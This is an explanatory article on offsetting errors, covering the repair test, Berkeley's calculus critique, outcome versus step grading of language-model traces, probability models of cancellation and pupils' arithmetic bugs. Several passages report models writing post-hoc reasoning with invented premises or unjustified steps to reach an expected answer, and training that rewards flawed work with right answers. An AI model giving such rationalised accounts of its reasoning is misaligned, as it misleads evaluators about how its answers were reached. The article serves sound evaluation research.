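# Offsetting errors in the evaluation of reasoning, code and agent tasks

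## What it means for errors to offset each other

Offsetting errors are two or more mistakes that would each make the final output wrong on their own but together leave it right. They can occur in a sum, a proof, a computer program or the actions of an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching a database or editing files). They are a problem for evaluation because graders usually compare the final output with a known correct one, and a match does not reveal these mistakes.

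Suppose a solver has to work out 17 × 6 + 48, which equals 150. The solver writes 17 × 6 = 112, which is ten too many, then adds 48 but forgets to carry the one from 2 + 8. The missed carry lowers the sum by ten, so the solver still arrives at 150. If the solver corrected only the product, adding 102 + 48 with the missed carry would give 140, and if the solver corrected only the addition, 112 + 48 would give 160.

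These two repairs are examples of the repair test, which is to correct one error, keep the others, recompute, and see whether the output becomes wrong. Errors offset each other when correcting any one of them alone makes a right output wrong. The test also works for longer chains, such as three errors of +10, −4 and −6. The errors have to be corrected one at a time, because a solver who corrects them all at once gets 150 again and can't tell that they cancelled. The test is harder to run on a real model or program than on a sum, since someone has to redo the rest of the work with the remaining errors intact.

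The philosopher George Berkeley described offsetting errors in *The Analyst* (1734), a critique of the calculus of his day. He agreed that its users got true results but objected to their reasoning, and he used the tangent to a parabola to show how two false steps could lead to a true result. The tangent is found by calculating the subtangent, which is the distance along the axis from the point directly below or above a point on the curve to the place where the tangent crosses the axis. Berkeley used algebraic symbols, but numbers make the cancellation easier to see. On the curve y² = x, the subtangent at (1, 1) is 2. If x increases by 3, the curve rises to (4, 2). The method computes the subtangent as y · dx / dy, where dx and dy are the increases in x and y.

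One error is in the triangle, where the formula uses the rise of the curve, which is 1, instead of the rise of the tangent line, which is 1.5. The other is in the rule for dy, which drops the square of dy and so gives 1.5 for the rise of the curve. Together, the two errors give the correct result, 3 / 1.5 = 2. Repairing only the rule for dy gives 3 / 1 = 3. Repairing only the triangle, by adding the missing half unit between curve and tangent to the inflated dy, gives 3 / 2 = 1.5. Berkeley called the two errors "equal and contrary" and remarked that nobody who made only one of them would have reached the true solution, which is essentially the repair test.

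*George Berkeley*, a page on the history of the calculus, objects that the argument in this example is circular because it relies on the tangent that Apollonius had already found for the parabola, and finding that tangent amounts to finding the derivative. The page also defends discarding small quantities as closely related to taking a limit, which would leave no errors to cancel. Both are serious objections to Berkeley's view of the calculus, but the circularity is less of a problem for the repair test, which always needs a correct value from somewhere.

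### What graders look at

Berkeley's more general point was that a true conclusion proves neither the premises nor the inference. Modern evaluation still relies on conclusions through outcome grading, which scores only the final answer, test result or end state. In mathematics, a script compares the last line of a solution with the answer key. For programs, graders usually use a test suite, which consists of inputs and an oracle. The oracle is whatever decides whether the program's behaviour is correct, such as a stored expected output or a second implementation of the same program.

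SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built on issues reported in popular Python projects, works this way. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by the AI developer Anthropic. For agents, the grader inspects the end state. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

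A model's trace is the written steps by which it reaches an answer. An agent's trajectory is the record of its actions, observations and messages during a task. Step checking means judging these intermediate steps as well as the result.

Outcome grading is popular because it is cheap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a reward of 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and adds that such a reward does not explain which step caused the success or failure. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) has an equally short formula for step checking: a step scores 1 if it is free of errors and 0 if not, and the score of the whole solution is the product of the scores of its steps. The sum above therefore earns a 1 for its outcome and 0 × 0 = 0 for its steps. (The automatic checker in the same paper might well pass it, as its prompt leaves out calculation errors on the ground that function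 calls can often deal with those.)

Language model researchers already know that the two scores can disagree. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) treats final-answer error and trace error as separate quantities. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) calls a right final answer with incomplete or incorrect reasoning a "false positive", and the term is still used. A narrower term is more useful here. A flawed correct result is a right final output whose work contains at least one genuine error. This excludes a proof that has a gap but no false statement.

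### Other routes from faulty work to a right answer

A result can be correct despite an error because the output does not depend on the branch or side remark containing it. Such an error is unused, and no second error is needed to cancel it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions that language models wrote to hard physics questions. In one, the model misdescribed the phase of a wave leaving a slab of material, but the question asked only for the amplitude.

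A repaired error is one that the solver later corrects. Another of these models wrote that a Choi rank was one, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and reached the correct bound. Repairs can also be silent, which makes them hard to distinguish from unused errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted the false claim "not(True) evaluates to True" in a model's working. The model continued with the right value, never mentioned the claim, and got the right answer. Human annotators labelled this as bypassing the claim, but under the automatic judge's prompt it counted as a correction.

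A single mistake is absorbed when a later operation removes its effect. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solver who finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks for |x|. Rounding or a threshold can also absorb an error. In the physics study, a model had to count how many values in a set were below 14. Among other mistakes, it treated two values as equal when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right.

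Sometimes a wrong rule happens to give the right answer for a particular input. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Education researchers call such a rule a buggy procedure when a learner applies it consistently. Mang and colleagues also describe a less obvious case. A model had to undo a geometric process six times but undid it only twice, because it counted reversing each of the process's three operations as undoing the whole process. Applying this process twice returns every point to where it started, so undoing it twice gives the same result as undoing it six times.

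The correct answer may also not come from the working at all, because the solver recalled or guessed it. In one example from Mang and colleagues, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, the correct answer. They suspect that models often remember such answers from their training data, though they call the evidence correlational. Guesses matter most where a model gets many attempts. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) point out in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that Pass@k, a common measure of whether at least one of k attempts gives the right answer, counts a lucky guess the same as sound reasoning.

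The repair test shows that the wrong equation and the jump from −827 to 73 are not a cancelling pair, though they look like one. Correcting the equation but keeping the jump still gives 73. The output also stays the same after correcting an error that was unused, absorbed or already repaired by the solver, and after replacing the digit-striking rule with proper division.

Outcome grading gives all of these solutions the same mark as a flawless one. Strict step checking fails all of them if the checker finds the errors, so neither grade shows which solutions contain a pair of errors that cancel.

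### Where published categories put cancelling pairs

Researchers who sort by hand the solutions that contain errors but reach the correct result have mostly not counted cancelling pairs separately either. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such solutions among their 237. Eight contained an error that was repaired or was in an exploratory branch, seven contained a false supplementary claim, and seven contained a numerical or algebraic error that left the requested conclusion unchanged. In the remaining two, the argument for the answer failed.

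At least one of the seven numerical and algebraic cases is a genuine cancellation. A superfluous factor, which equals 1 or −1 for odd *n*, entered two parts of a calculation and squared to one. Removing it from only one part gives the formula the wrong sign for some values of *n*, such as 3, while correcting the misunderstanding behind both leaves the formula right. Whether this is a case of offsetting errors depends on what counts as an error. If each faulty line counts, the two offset each other, but if the error is the single false belief behind them, the case is closer to a wrong rule that happens to fit. Counting lines seems the better convention, since a solver or checker may well catch one appearance of the factor and miss the other.

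Mang and colleagues used a grading prompt that puts "double errors canceling out" in the same class as early rounding and sign errors that an absolute value removes. They found 15 cases of this class in their manual analysis, but readers can't tell from that total how many were cancellations.

Papers also disagree on whether repaired and unused errors count. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the earliest false assertion in a solution even if the model later took it back or never used it. The grader in *Cliff* (2026) was instructed never to flag a failed attempt that the solver later corrects, or a minor slip that changes nothing later. *OPV* (2025) likewise treats a step as correct if a sound revision follows. A solver who writes 112, notices, and changes it to 102 has made an error under the first rule but not the other two. Two published rates of flawed correct results can differ for this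 reason alone.

In long tasks the choice of rule could affect many labels. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracked 331 errors in 50 failed agent runs, excluding the one critical error in each run. The agents later repaired 205 of them. Another 22 were never corrected but had no effect, as when an agent counted four search results as two and no later decision used the count. The other 104 persisted to the end. Because every run failed, none produced a flawed correct result. The study does, however, define a "decisive" error using a test that resembles the repair test in reverse. An error is decisive if correcting that step, with everything before it unchanged and the rest of the run allowed to go right, would have turned failure into success. The repair test starts from a success instead and leaves the other errors in place.

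Software testers use the term "coincidental correctness" for cases in which faulty code runs but the program's output is right. The term covers both absorbed errors and cancelling ones. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults automatically, describes the cancelling kind. An added fault can counteract the error produced by the original one, so that the output is correct while both are active.

### Why the difference matters

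If someone needs only the value of 17 × 6 + 48, an answer of 150 is good enough however the solver reached it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* recommends outcome-based feedback for similar reasons, for tasks with a reliable and complete way of evaluating the result. But an evaluation normally uses a few tasks to predict performance on others, and the kind of error matters for that prediction.

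If 48 is changed to 45, the solver who believes that 17 × 6 is 112 has no carry to drop and answers 157 instead of 147. If the product is instead changed to 23 × 4, which the solver gets right, dropping the carry in 92 + 48 gives 130 instead of 140. The two errors cancelled in the first task only because it happened to trigger both, in equal and opposite amounts.

An unused error may do no harm on any input. The physics model can misdescribe the phase of the wave without getting an answer wrong, as long as the questions concern its amplitude. The absorbed sign error does no harm when the question asks for |x|, but it makes the answer wrong when the question asks for x. Striking out common digits fails on 12/24, which it turns into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

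All this assumes that the mistakes recur. A fault in a program does, because it stays in the code until somebody changes it, and a pupil with a fixed habit will repeat it too. A slip of attention may never recur. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get 17 × 6 right on the next attempt. If it then still drops the carry, it answers 140, and its score falls because its multiplication improved. Similarly, when a programmer fixes one of two offsetting faults, a test that used to pass now fails, and the fix appears to be the cause.

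## How likely errors are to cancel

Two errors offset each other only if the second exactly undoes the remaining effect of the first. Some kinds of error do this much more easily than others.

To cancel an earlier error, an additive error needs the right size as well as the right direction. In the sum 17 × 6 + 48, the solver's product was ten too high, and the missed carry took ten off. If the task is 17 × 6 × 3 + 48, the tripling turns the extra ten into thirty. The missed carry still removes only ten, so the solver answers 374 instead of 354. In general, if the first error adds d to a value x, and the steps between the two errors turn x into f(x), the first error changes the result of those steps by f(x + d) − f(x). The second error therefore has to add −(f(x + d) − f(x)).

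A sign error multiplies a quantity by −1, so two sign errors always cancel if each reverses the whole running result. They may not cancel if they reverse different parts of the calculation. For example, a solver who needs a + b but flips the sign of a and then the sign of the total gets a − b.

Errors from a wrong convention cancel when a solver or program uses the same convention to write a value and to read it. Suppose a program should number the months from 1 but numbers them from 0. It stores March as 2 and reads 2 as March, so a test that saves a date and loads it again passes. The two errors match without any coincidence because one misunderstanding produces both. If a programmer corrects only the part that writes, the program stores March as 3 and loads it as April.

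### Sign flips over many steps

The sign case can be calculated with a simple model, which is illustrative and not an estimate for any real system. In the model, a calculation has n steps, and each step wrongly flips the sign with probability e, independently of the others. The final sign is right if the number of flips is even.

Let q be the chance that the sign is right before a given step. Afterwards it is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, because a right sign has to survive the step and a wrong one has to flip back. Each step therefore multiplies the distance between q and 1/2 by 1 − 2e. Since q starts at 1, the chance of a right sign after n steps is (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2. This includes the traces without any flip, which have probability (1 − e)^n. Subtracting them leaves the chance of a right sign with at least one flip:

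(1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2 − (1 − e)^n

With ten steps and a 5% chance of a sign flip at each, 67.4% of traces end with the right sign and 59.9% contain no flip. So 7.6% of all traces, or about 11% of those with the right sign, contain flips that cancel. Almost all of these contain exactly two flips. They all pass the repair test, because correcting one flip leaves an odd number of flips and therefore the wrong sign, so the 11% includes only offsetting errors.

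If e falls from 5% to 1%, the share of traces with cancellations falls from 7.6% to 0.4%, because a cancellation requires at least two flips, each of them rare. Cancellations are more common in longer traces. With 50 steps and e at 5%, 43% of all traces and 85% of those with the right sign contain flips that cancel, but the sign is right only about half the time.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) analysed a more general version of this process in *Faith and Fate*. Each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a step that starts from a wrong value reaches the right one by chance with probability at most r (they write c). As the number of steps grows, the upper bound on the chance of a right result approaches r/(r + ε). For sign flips, r and ε are both e, so the limit is 1/2. For tasks such as long multiplication, Dziri and colleagues argue that r is much smaller than ε. If ε is 5% and r is 0.1%,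 the limit is about 2%. Their r covers more than cancellation, because a step can turn a wrong input into the right output without making a second error.

### The size of the answer space

Recovery by chance is rare in multiplication because so many wrong answers are possible. If errors made the final answer random, it would be right about half the time for a yes/no question and about once in a thousand times for a three-digit integer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) makes an early version of this argument. Of 50 right answers that a model gave to mathematics questions, only one came from incorrect reasoning, and the paper suggests that this is because free-response answers are hard to reach by coincidence.

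The answer space may be smaller than it looks, however. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted the answers to about 7,400 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems without answer options. They found that 56% had a short answer of a type with few possible values. Whole numbers from −10 to 10 accounted for 24% of the problems, and a random guess among these 21 values is right 4.8% of the time. A model that always answered "2" would score 2.69% on the whole set. (The paper also gives a score of 20.6% for guessing uniformly among the ten most common answers. That can only be the share of problems that have one of these ten answers, since such a guesser cannot do better than the most common answer does alone.)

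The chance that errors cancel also depends on the sizes they can take. If a slip replaces the tens digit of 102 with a random wrong digit, only nine results are possible, and one of them adds the ten that the missed carry removes. When both errors happen, they cancel one time in nine, even though the answer is a three-digit integer.

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models the chance that flawed reasoning picks the right option on a multiple-choice question as λ/n + (1 − λ)p, where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and p is how strongly the model favors the right option despite its flawed reasoning. With four options and λ at one half, the chance is 42.5% if p is 0.6 and 17.5% if p is 0.1, compared with 25% for random guessing alone. Wrong options that are easy to rule out raise p, while tempting ones lower it.

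Their training experiments are consistent with this, though they don't measure p directly. The language model Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% after training on questions with one tempting wrong option, but 39.9% after training on questions with one weak wrong option. A random guess is right half the time on both kinds of question.

### Errors that depend on each other

Language models' errors are often not independent. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, asked Llama-3-8B to calculate 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y. It failed mainly when one of the two numbers was large and the other small, so the chance of an error depended heavily on the input. Errors can also cause further errors. *FoE* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrected a later error in a trace but left the earlier errors that had led to it. New errors still followed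 in over 84% of cases.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption of a constant error rate. They gave models a dictionary of numbers, had them keep a running total over many turns, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

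This dependence makes cancellation more common in the sign model. Suppose the chance of a flip is 5% until the first flip and 10% after it. Over ten steps, 11.9% of traces then end with the right sign despite flips, compared with 7.6% when the chance stays at 5%, and they make up 17% of all right signs instead of 11%. The total share of right signs rises from 67% to 72%, so an evaluator who looked only at the final sign would conclude that the solver had improved, although it had become less reliable.

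The effect can be larger if the same cause produces both errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models err on the same claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models err on 0.5% of claims if the errors are independent and on 5% if they overlap as much as possible. The formula holds for any two events, so it also applies to two steps of one trace. If two steps each flip the sign 5% of the time, both flip in 0.25% of traces if the flips are independent. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text outputs of two models, both flip in 1.4% of traces. With a correlation of 1, both flip in 5% of traces and the final sign is never wrong.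 The 1.4% is only an illustration, because the correlation between steps of a trace may be quite different from the correlation between models.

Correlation helps errors cancel only when the common cause pushes them in opposite directions, as the wrong month numbering does. A solver who rounds up at every step makes errors that add up. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers often cluster on one attractive option, which leaves less chance of landing on the right one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both missed a question with three wrong options, they chose the same one substantially more often than the one time in three expected by chance. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

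Errors are least independent when the model already has an answer before it starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it wrote any reasoning. Altering those activations could change the answer, and the written reasoning then sometimes contained invented premises or a conclusion that did not follow from them.

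*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) shows how a model can make an error to reach an answer it was given. Researchers gave a model a pupil's wrong answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. In one case the model correctly worked out 10, then subtracted a number without justification to reach the required 4. A model could also correct a faulty calculation this way if the answer it expects is right. Suppose it wrongly gets 16 and subtracts 6 because it expects 10. The two errors pass the repair test, since correcting the 16 and keeping the subtraction gives 4. But the model would probably not have subtracted anything if it had first got 10, so the errors don't cancel by coincidence, and a large answer space doesn't make this kind of cancellation less likely.

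Dziri and colleagues found that when a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The products range from 10,000 to 989,901, so random errors would almost never produce the right one. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many of the products in its training data. If so, it may have recalled the answers, and many of these flawed solutions involve no cancellation.

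*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for errors that models silently correct later in a trace. The search found such errors only on questions that were probably in the model's training data. This suggests that silent correction depends more on answers learned in training than on luck.

### The share of flawed work among right answers

A second illustrative model covers every route from faulty work to a right answer. Let s be the share of traces that are sound, and assume that sound traces always end in the right answer. Let c be the chance that a flawed trace does so too. The share of flawed work among right answers is then:

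(1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c)

For example, if 30 of 100 traces are sound and c is 0.1, seven of the 70 flawed traces reach the right answer. Seven of the 37 right answers are therefore flawed, which is 19%. The share depends on s and c as follows:

| Sound traces (s) | c = 0.001 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 19% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 47% | 82% |

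In the middle column, the share of right answers with flawed traces rises from 1.1% to 47%, although flawed traces are no more likely to reach the right answer. Difficulty alone therefore raises the share, because harder problems leave fewer sound traces among the right answers. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a higher share on harder mathematics problems for every model they examined.

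Wang and colleagues use the same formula for guessing, with c equal to 1/k for a question with k options. The sign model is another special case, in which 59.9% of traces are sound and 19% of the others end with the right sign, giving the 11% calculated earlier. In that model c consists entirely of cancellations, but in real traces it also includes all the other routes.

Cancellations may be a small part of this mixture. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to map how the steps of 1,260 traces depended on each other. For the models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. These are percentages of erroneous steps, so they can't be used as values of c, but they suggest that a long trace can contain many errors and still end correctly without any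 of them cancelling. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues sorted suggest the same.

The assumption that sound traces are always right is slightly too generous, since a model can reason correctly and then pick the wrong option or format its answer badly. The assumption that c stays the same as problems get harder is more doubtful. Wang and colleagues found that answers with few possible values were more common among the easiest MATH problems (69%) than among the hardest (46%), so flawed traces may reach the right answer less often on harder problems. But when s falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the ratio of flawed to sound traces grows 21-fold, so the share would still rise unless c fell to a twenty-first of its value or less.

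Training can change c as well. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that flawed work was most common among right answers on problems that a model seldom got right, as the formula predicts. But when they trained a model by rewarding right final answers, the flawed share stayed near 30% while accuracy improved. With a constant c, the share would have fallen. For it to stay at 30% while accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, for example, c would have to rise from 7% to 31%. The training may have taught the model to reach right answers by faulty means, because it rewarded flawed attempts with right answers as much as sound ones. Alternatively, the language model that judged the attempts may have wrongly flagged a fairly constant share of the sound ones.

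## Wrong procedures that give right answers in school mathematics

The calculations in the previous section suit random errors. But pupils' arithmetic errors often come from buggy procedures, which are wrong rules that give the right answer to some problems.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied such rules in the 1970s and called them bugs. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, argue that pupils follow procedures remarkably well but often follow the wrong ones. They give the example of a pupil who worked these five sums:

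- 41 + 9 = 50
- 328 + 917 = 1345
- 989 + 52 = 1141
- 66 + 887 = 1053
- 216 + 13 = 229

The three answers in the middle are each 100 too high. The pupil correctly carries a one from the units to the tens, but then adds the same one to the hundreds. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who keeps the carry on their fingers might do this by forgetting to bend the finger back. In 41 + 9 the pupil also forgets, but the answer is still right because there is no hundreds column. In 216 + 13 there is nothing to carry. A worksheet of two-digit sums would therefore never reveal the problem.

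Teachers easily miss such rules even when the answers are wrong. One teacher thought for much of the school year that another pupil's mistakes were random. The pupil was in fact writing down the digit he should have carried and dropping the units digit, in both addition and multiplication.

To find these rules automatically, Brown and Burton split a skill such as subtraction into small procedures, like borrowing or finding the difference in one column. They stored an average of two or three wrong versions of each procedure alongside the correct one. Their program swaps in a wrong version, works the pupil's problems with it, and compares the results with the pupil's answers. If they match, the program reports that wrong version as its diagnosis.

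The program sometimes has to combine more than one wrong version. For example, a pupil may carry incorrectly and also believe that 8 + 7 is 17. Such combinations are called compound bugs, and their effects are hard to predict because one error can change what the other does. Brown and colleagues also point out that a pupil can have many misconceptions and still get a particular problem right.

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), Brown and Burton applied the method to 20,000 test items from 1,300 pupils. Orey's *Error Patterns* (1987) describes the library of wrong procedures used by DEBUGGY, the later version of the program. The library contained 110 single bugs and 20 compound ones, collected from 1,325 pupils who each took a 15-item subtraction test. Both papers probably describe the same set of answers, since 1,325 × 15 is just under 20,000.

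In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) say that a pupil has a bug only if a wrong procedure generates the pupil's answers on an entire test, down to the digits. The procedure therefore has to predict which problems the pupil gets right as well as which ones they get wrong. Brown and VanLehn call unsystematic errors slips, in which the pupil does something unintended.

### A wrong rule that gives 35

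*Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) reports that nearly all subtraction errors occur on problems that need borrowing. The most common bug it lists is subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. This bug appears 124 times, almost twice as often as the next most common. A pupil who has it answers 45 to 71 − 36, because 7 − 3 is 4 and 6 − 1 is 5.

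Now suppose the pupil learns half of the borrowing procedure. They see that 71 − 36 needs borrowing and reduce the 7 to 6, but they still take the smaller units digit from the larger. The tens give 6 − 3 = 3 and the units give 6 − 1 = 5, so the pupil gets 35, which is the right answer.

To see how often this happens, let t be the top units digit and b the bottom one. When the problem needs borrowing, the correct units digit is 10 + t − b, but the pupil writes b − t. The two are equal only if b is five more than t. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 have b no larger than t, so they need no borrowing and the pupil gets them right. Of the 45 pairs that need borrowing, the pupil gets five right: 0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. For the other 40, the answer is wrong by 2(b − t) − 10, which is at most 8 in either direction.

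A test without borrowing will never reveal this rule, however long the test is. A pupil who follows the rule scores about 60% if the units digits are random, and about 11% if every problem needs borrowing.

The right answer to 71 − 36 comes from one wrong rule that happens to work for these numbers. If the pupil adds the missing ten, subtracting the smaller number from the larger gives 11 − 6, which is 5, the same as 6 − 1. The answer stays at 35, so the repair test finds no offsetting errors.

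### Where the rules come from

Brown and VanLehn developed repair theory to explain why pupils have some bugs and not others. In the theory, a pupil follows a procedure with a missing step until they reach an impasse, where the next action seems impossible. They then improvise a repair to carry on. The theory also includes "critics", rules that reject repairs whose results look unreasonable.

This could explain the pupil who gets 35. If the pupil reduces the 7 to 6 but skips adding ten to the units, they cannot take 6 from 1, so they take 1 from 6.

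Brown and VanLehn wanted the theory to generate the bugs that pupils have, but not procedures so absurd that an expert would never expect to see them. They admit that the part that produces incomplete procedures has known weaknesses. They also do not claim that pupils learn the whole procedure and then forget a step, since a pupil may never have learned that step.

VanLehn later described four bugs that plausibly come from the same gap, which is that the pupil does not know how to borrow from a zero. All four give the right answers to 345 − 102 and 345 − 129, and all four fail on 207 − 169, which is 38:

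| What the pupil does when the next digit is zero | Answer to 207 − 169 |
|---|---|
| Takes the smaller units digit from the larger | 42 |
| Writes zero in the units column | 40 |
| Changes the zero to a one and borrows anyway | 58 |
| Leaves the zero as it is and borrows anyway | 48 |

These pupils borrow correctly in 345 − 129, so their answers there are not flawed correct results. Their procedure is incomplete, but the gap matters only when a zero appears. The pupil who gets 35 for 71 − 36, by contrast, makes an error on a problem they get right. Checking the steps could distinguish these two cases, but a test score cannot.

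Sleeman offers another explanation in *Mis-generalization* (1984). He thinks some pupils work out rules for themselves from examples, and that several rules often fit the same examples. A pupil who sees a teacher turn 3X = 6 into X = 6/3 may conclude that X is the number on the right divided by the number on the left, or that it is the larger number divided by the smaller. The second rule also gives the right answer for 4X = 12, but it turns 6X = 3 into X = 2 instead of 1/2.

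Sleeman also mentions a group of pupils, reported by Brown and VanLehn, who learned borrowing only from two-column problems and concluded that one should always borrow from the leftmost column. That is the correct column in two-column problems, so every exercise they had seen supported the wrong rule.

Sleeman objects that repair theory does not explain why all pupils should reach the same impasses, and that it uses one mechanism common to everyone to explain differences between individuals. He accepts that both explanations may be right in different situations. Under either explanation, a wrong rule is likely to work on the kinds of problem the pupil has already practised, so a test that closely resembles the exercises is poorly suited to finding it.

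### A pair of wrong rules that cancel

Pupils can also have two wrong rules that offset each other. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, studied arithmetic with positive and negative numbers at a junior high school in Urbana, Illinois. The teachers there taught pupils to subtract by keeping the first number, changing the sign of the second, and adding. So 7 − 8 becomes 7 + (−8), which is −1.

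Tatsuoka and colleagues list several ways a pupil might reach −1. In one, the pupil changes the sign of the wrong number and gets −7 + 8. This equals 1, but the pupil also follows a wrong rule for addition, giving the answer the sign of the first number, and so writes −1.

These errors pass the repair test because correcting only one of them gives a wrong answer. The pupil answers 1 if they convert the problem correctly to 7 + (−8) but keep the wrong sign rule, or if they keep the wrong conversion but add correctly.

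The test that Tatsuoka and colleagues used has nine types of subtraction problem, such as 8 − 6, 2 − 11 and −6 − (−8). Applying the two errors to each type shows how they interact:

| Conversion to addition | Sign of the answer | Answer to 7 − 8 | Types right, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | −1 | 9 |
| Correct | Sign of the first number | 1 | 7 |
| Changes the wrong sign | Correct | 1 | 0 |
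| Changes the wrong sign | Sign of the first number | −1 | 2 |

A pupil with both errors gets two types right. If they learn to add correctly, they get none right. If they learn the correct conversion instead, they get seven right, but the two they miss are the two they got right before.

Some other routes to −1 also contain several errors, but the errors do not cancel. For example, a pupil might forget to change any sign, which gives 7 + 8, and then subtract the smaller number from the larger and write a minus sign, as they always do. If this pupil learned the correct conversion, they would have 7 + (−8), and their other two habits would still produce −1.

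Tatsuoka and colleagues used the cancelling pair as a hypothetical case to show that a single answer cannot identify the pupil's rule. They do not report how many pupils had both errors, so the case shows that ordinary classroom mistakes can cancel, but not how often they do.

### Choosing problems that separate the rules

If a wrong rule gives the right answer to some problems, a test should include others on which it fails. Ideally, each likely rule should also give a different answer, so that the answer identifies the rule. The constructed bug and two from Langley and colleagues' list illustrate this:

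| Procedure | 68 − 25 | 71 − 36 | 81 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 | 35 | 43 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 43 | 45 | 57 |
| Adds ten to the units but does not reduce the tens | 43 | 45 | 53 |
| Reduces the tens but takes the smaller units digit from the larger | 43 | 35 | 47 |

The problem 68 − 25 does not test borrowing. With 71 − 36, a teacher can tell that some pupils are wrong but not which of two wrong rules they used, and a third wrong rule gives the right answer. With 81 − 38, the correct method and the three wrong rules all give different answers. All three problems use two-digit numbers and look about equally useful, so a test writer has to work through the likely wrong rules to notice the difference.

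Brown and Burton turned this kind of reasoning into a game for teachers, called BUGGY. The computer simulates a pupil with a bug, and the players set it problems until they think they know the bug. They must then predict the pupil's answers to five new problems. Where possible, the program chooses three problems on which the bug produces a wrong answer and two on which it produces the right one. It includes the latter because a player who understands the bug should also know when it leaves the answer correct.

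Players often chose problems that could only confirm their first idea. One student teacher saw the computer give 199 for 19 + 9, 236 for 23 + 6 and 818 for 81 + 8. He concluded that it wrote the bottom digit after the top number, so he predicted 812 for 8 + 12, but the answer was 128. The computer's rule was to attach the single digit to the end of the other number. He had always put the single digit at the bottom, where both rules gave the same answer.

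Brown and colleagues tested 24 student teachers before and after about an hour and a half with the game. Each test included seven sets of wrong answers that followed a consistent rule, so the group had 168 chances per test to identify a rule. The student teachers fully explained the rule in 55 cases before playing and in 75 afterwards. They did not attempt about 50 of the 168 either time, so lack of time probably explains some of the failures. But even after practice they explained fewer than half, and they were working from wrong answers, which offer far more clues than right answers do.

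No choice of problems can distinguish some rules from each other. Suppose a pupil gives 174 as the answer to 38 + 46. They may have added each column without carrying, giving 74, and then written the number of carries in front. Or they may have written the carried 1 next to the 3 and read the two digits as 13, making the left column 13 + 4 = 17. Brown and colleagues note that these two bugs always produce the same answers, so a teacher would have to watch the pupil or ask which method they used.

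Tatsuoka and colleagues used a more systematic method to describe how pupils add positive and negative numbers. They described each answer by how the pupil found its size and chose its sign. Pupils could find the size in three ways: correctly, by always adding the two numbers without their signs, or by always subtracting them. They could choose the sign in six ways, such as taking the sign of the larger number or always writing a plus. This gives 18 combinations.

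A pupil who answers 11 to −5 + 6 has added 5 and 6, but may have taken the sign from the larger number or from the second number, or may always make the answer positive. If the same pupil then answers 16 to 7 + (−9), the sign could come from the smaller number or from the first number, or the pupil may always make the answer positive. Only the last rule explains both answers. The computer picks each new problem to rule out some of the remaining combinations, and four problems are enough to identify any consistent rule among the 18.

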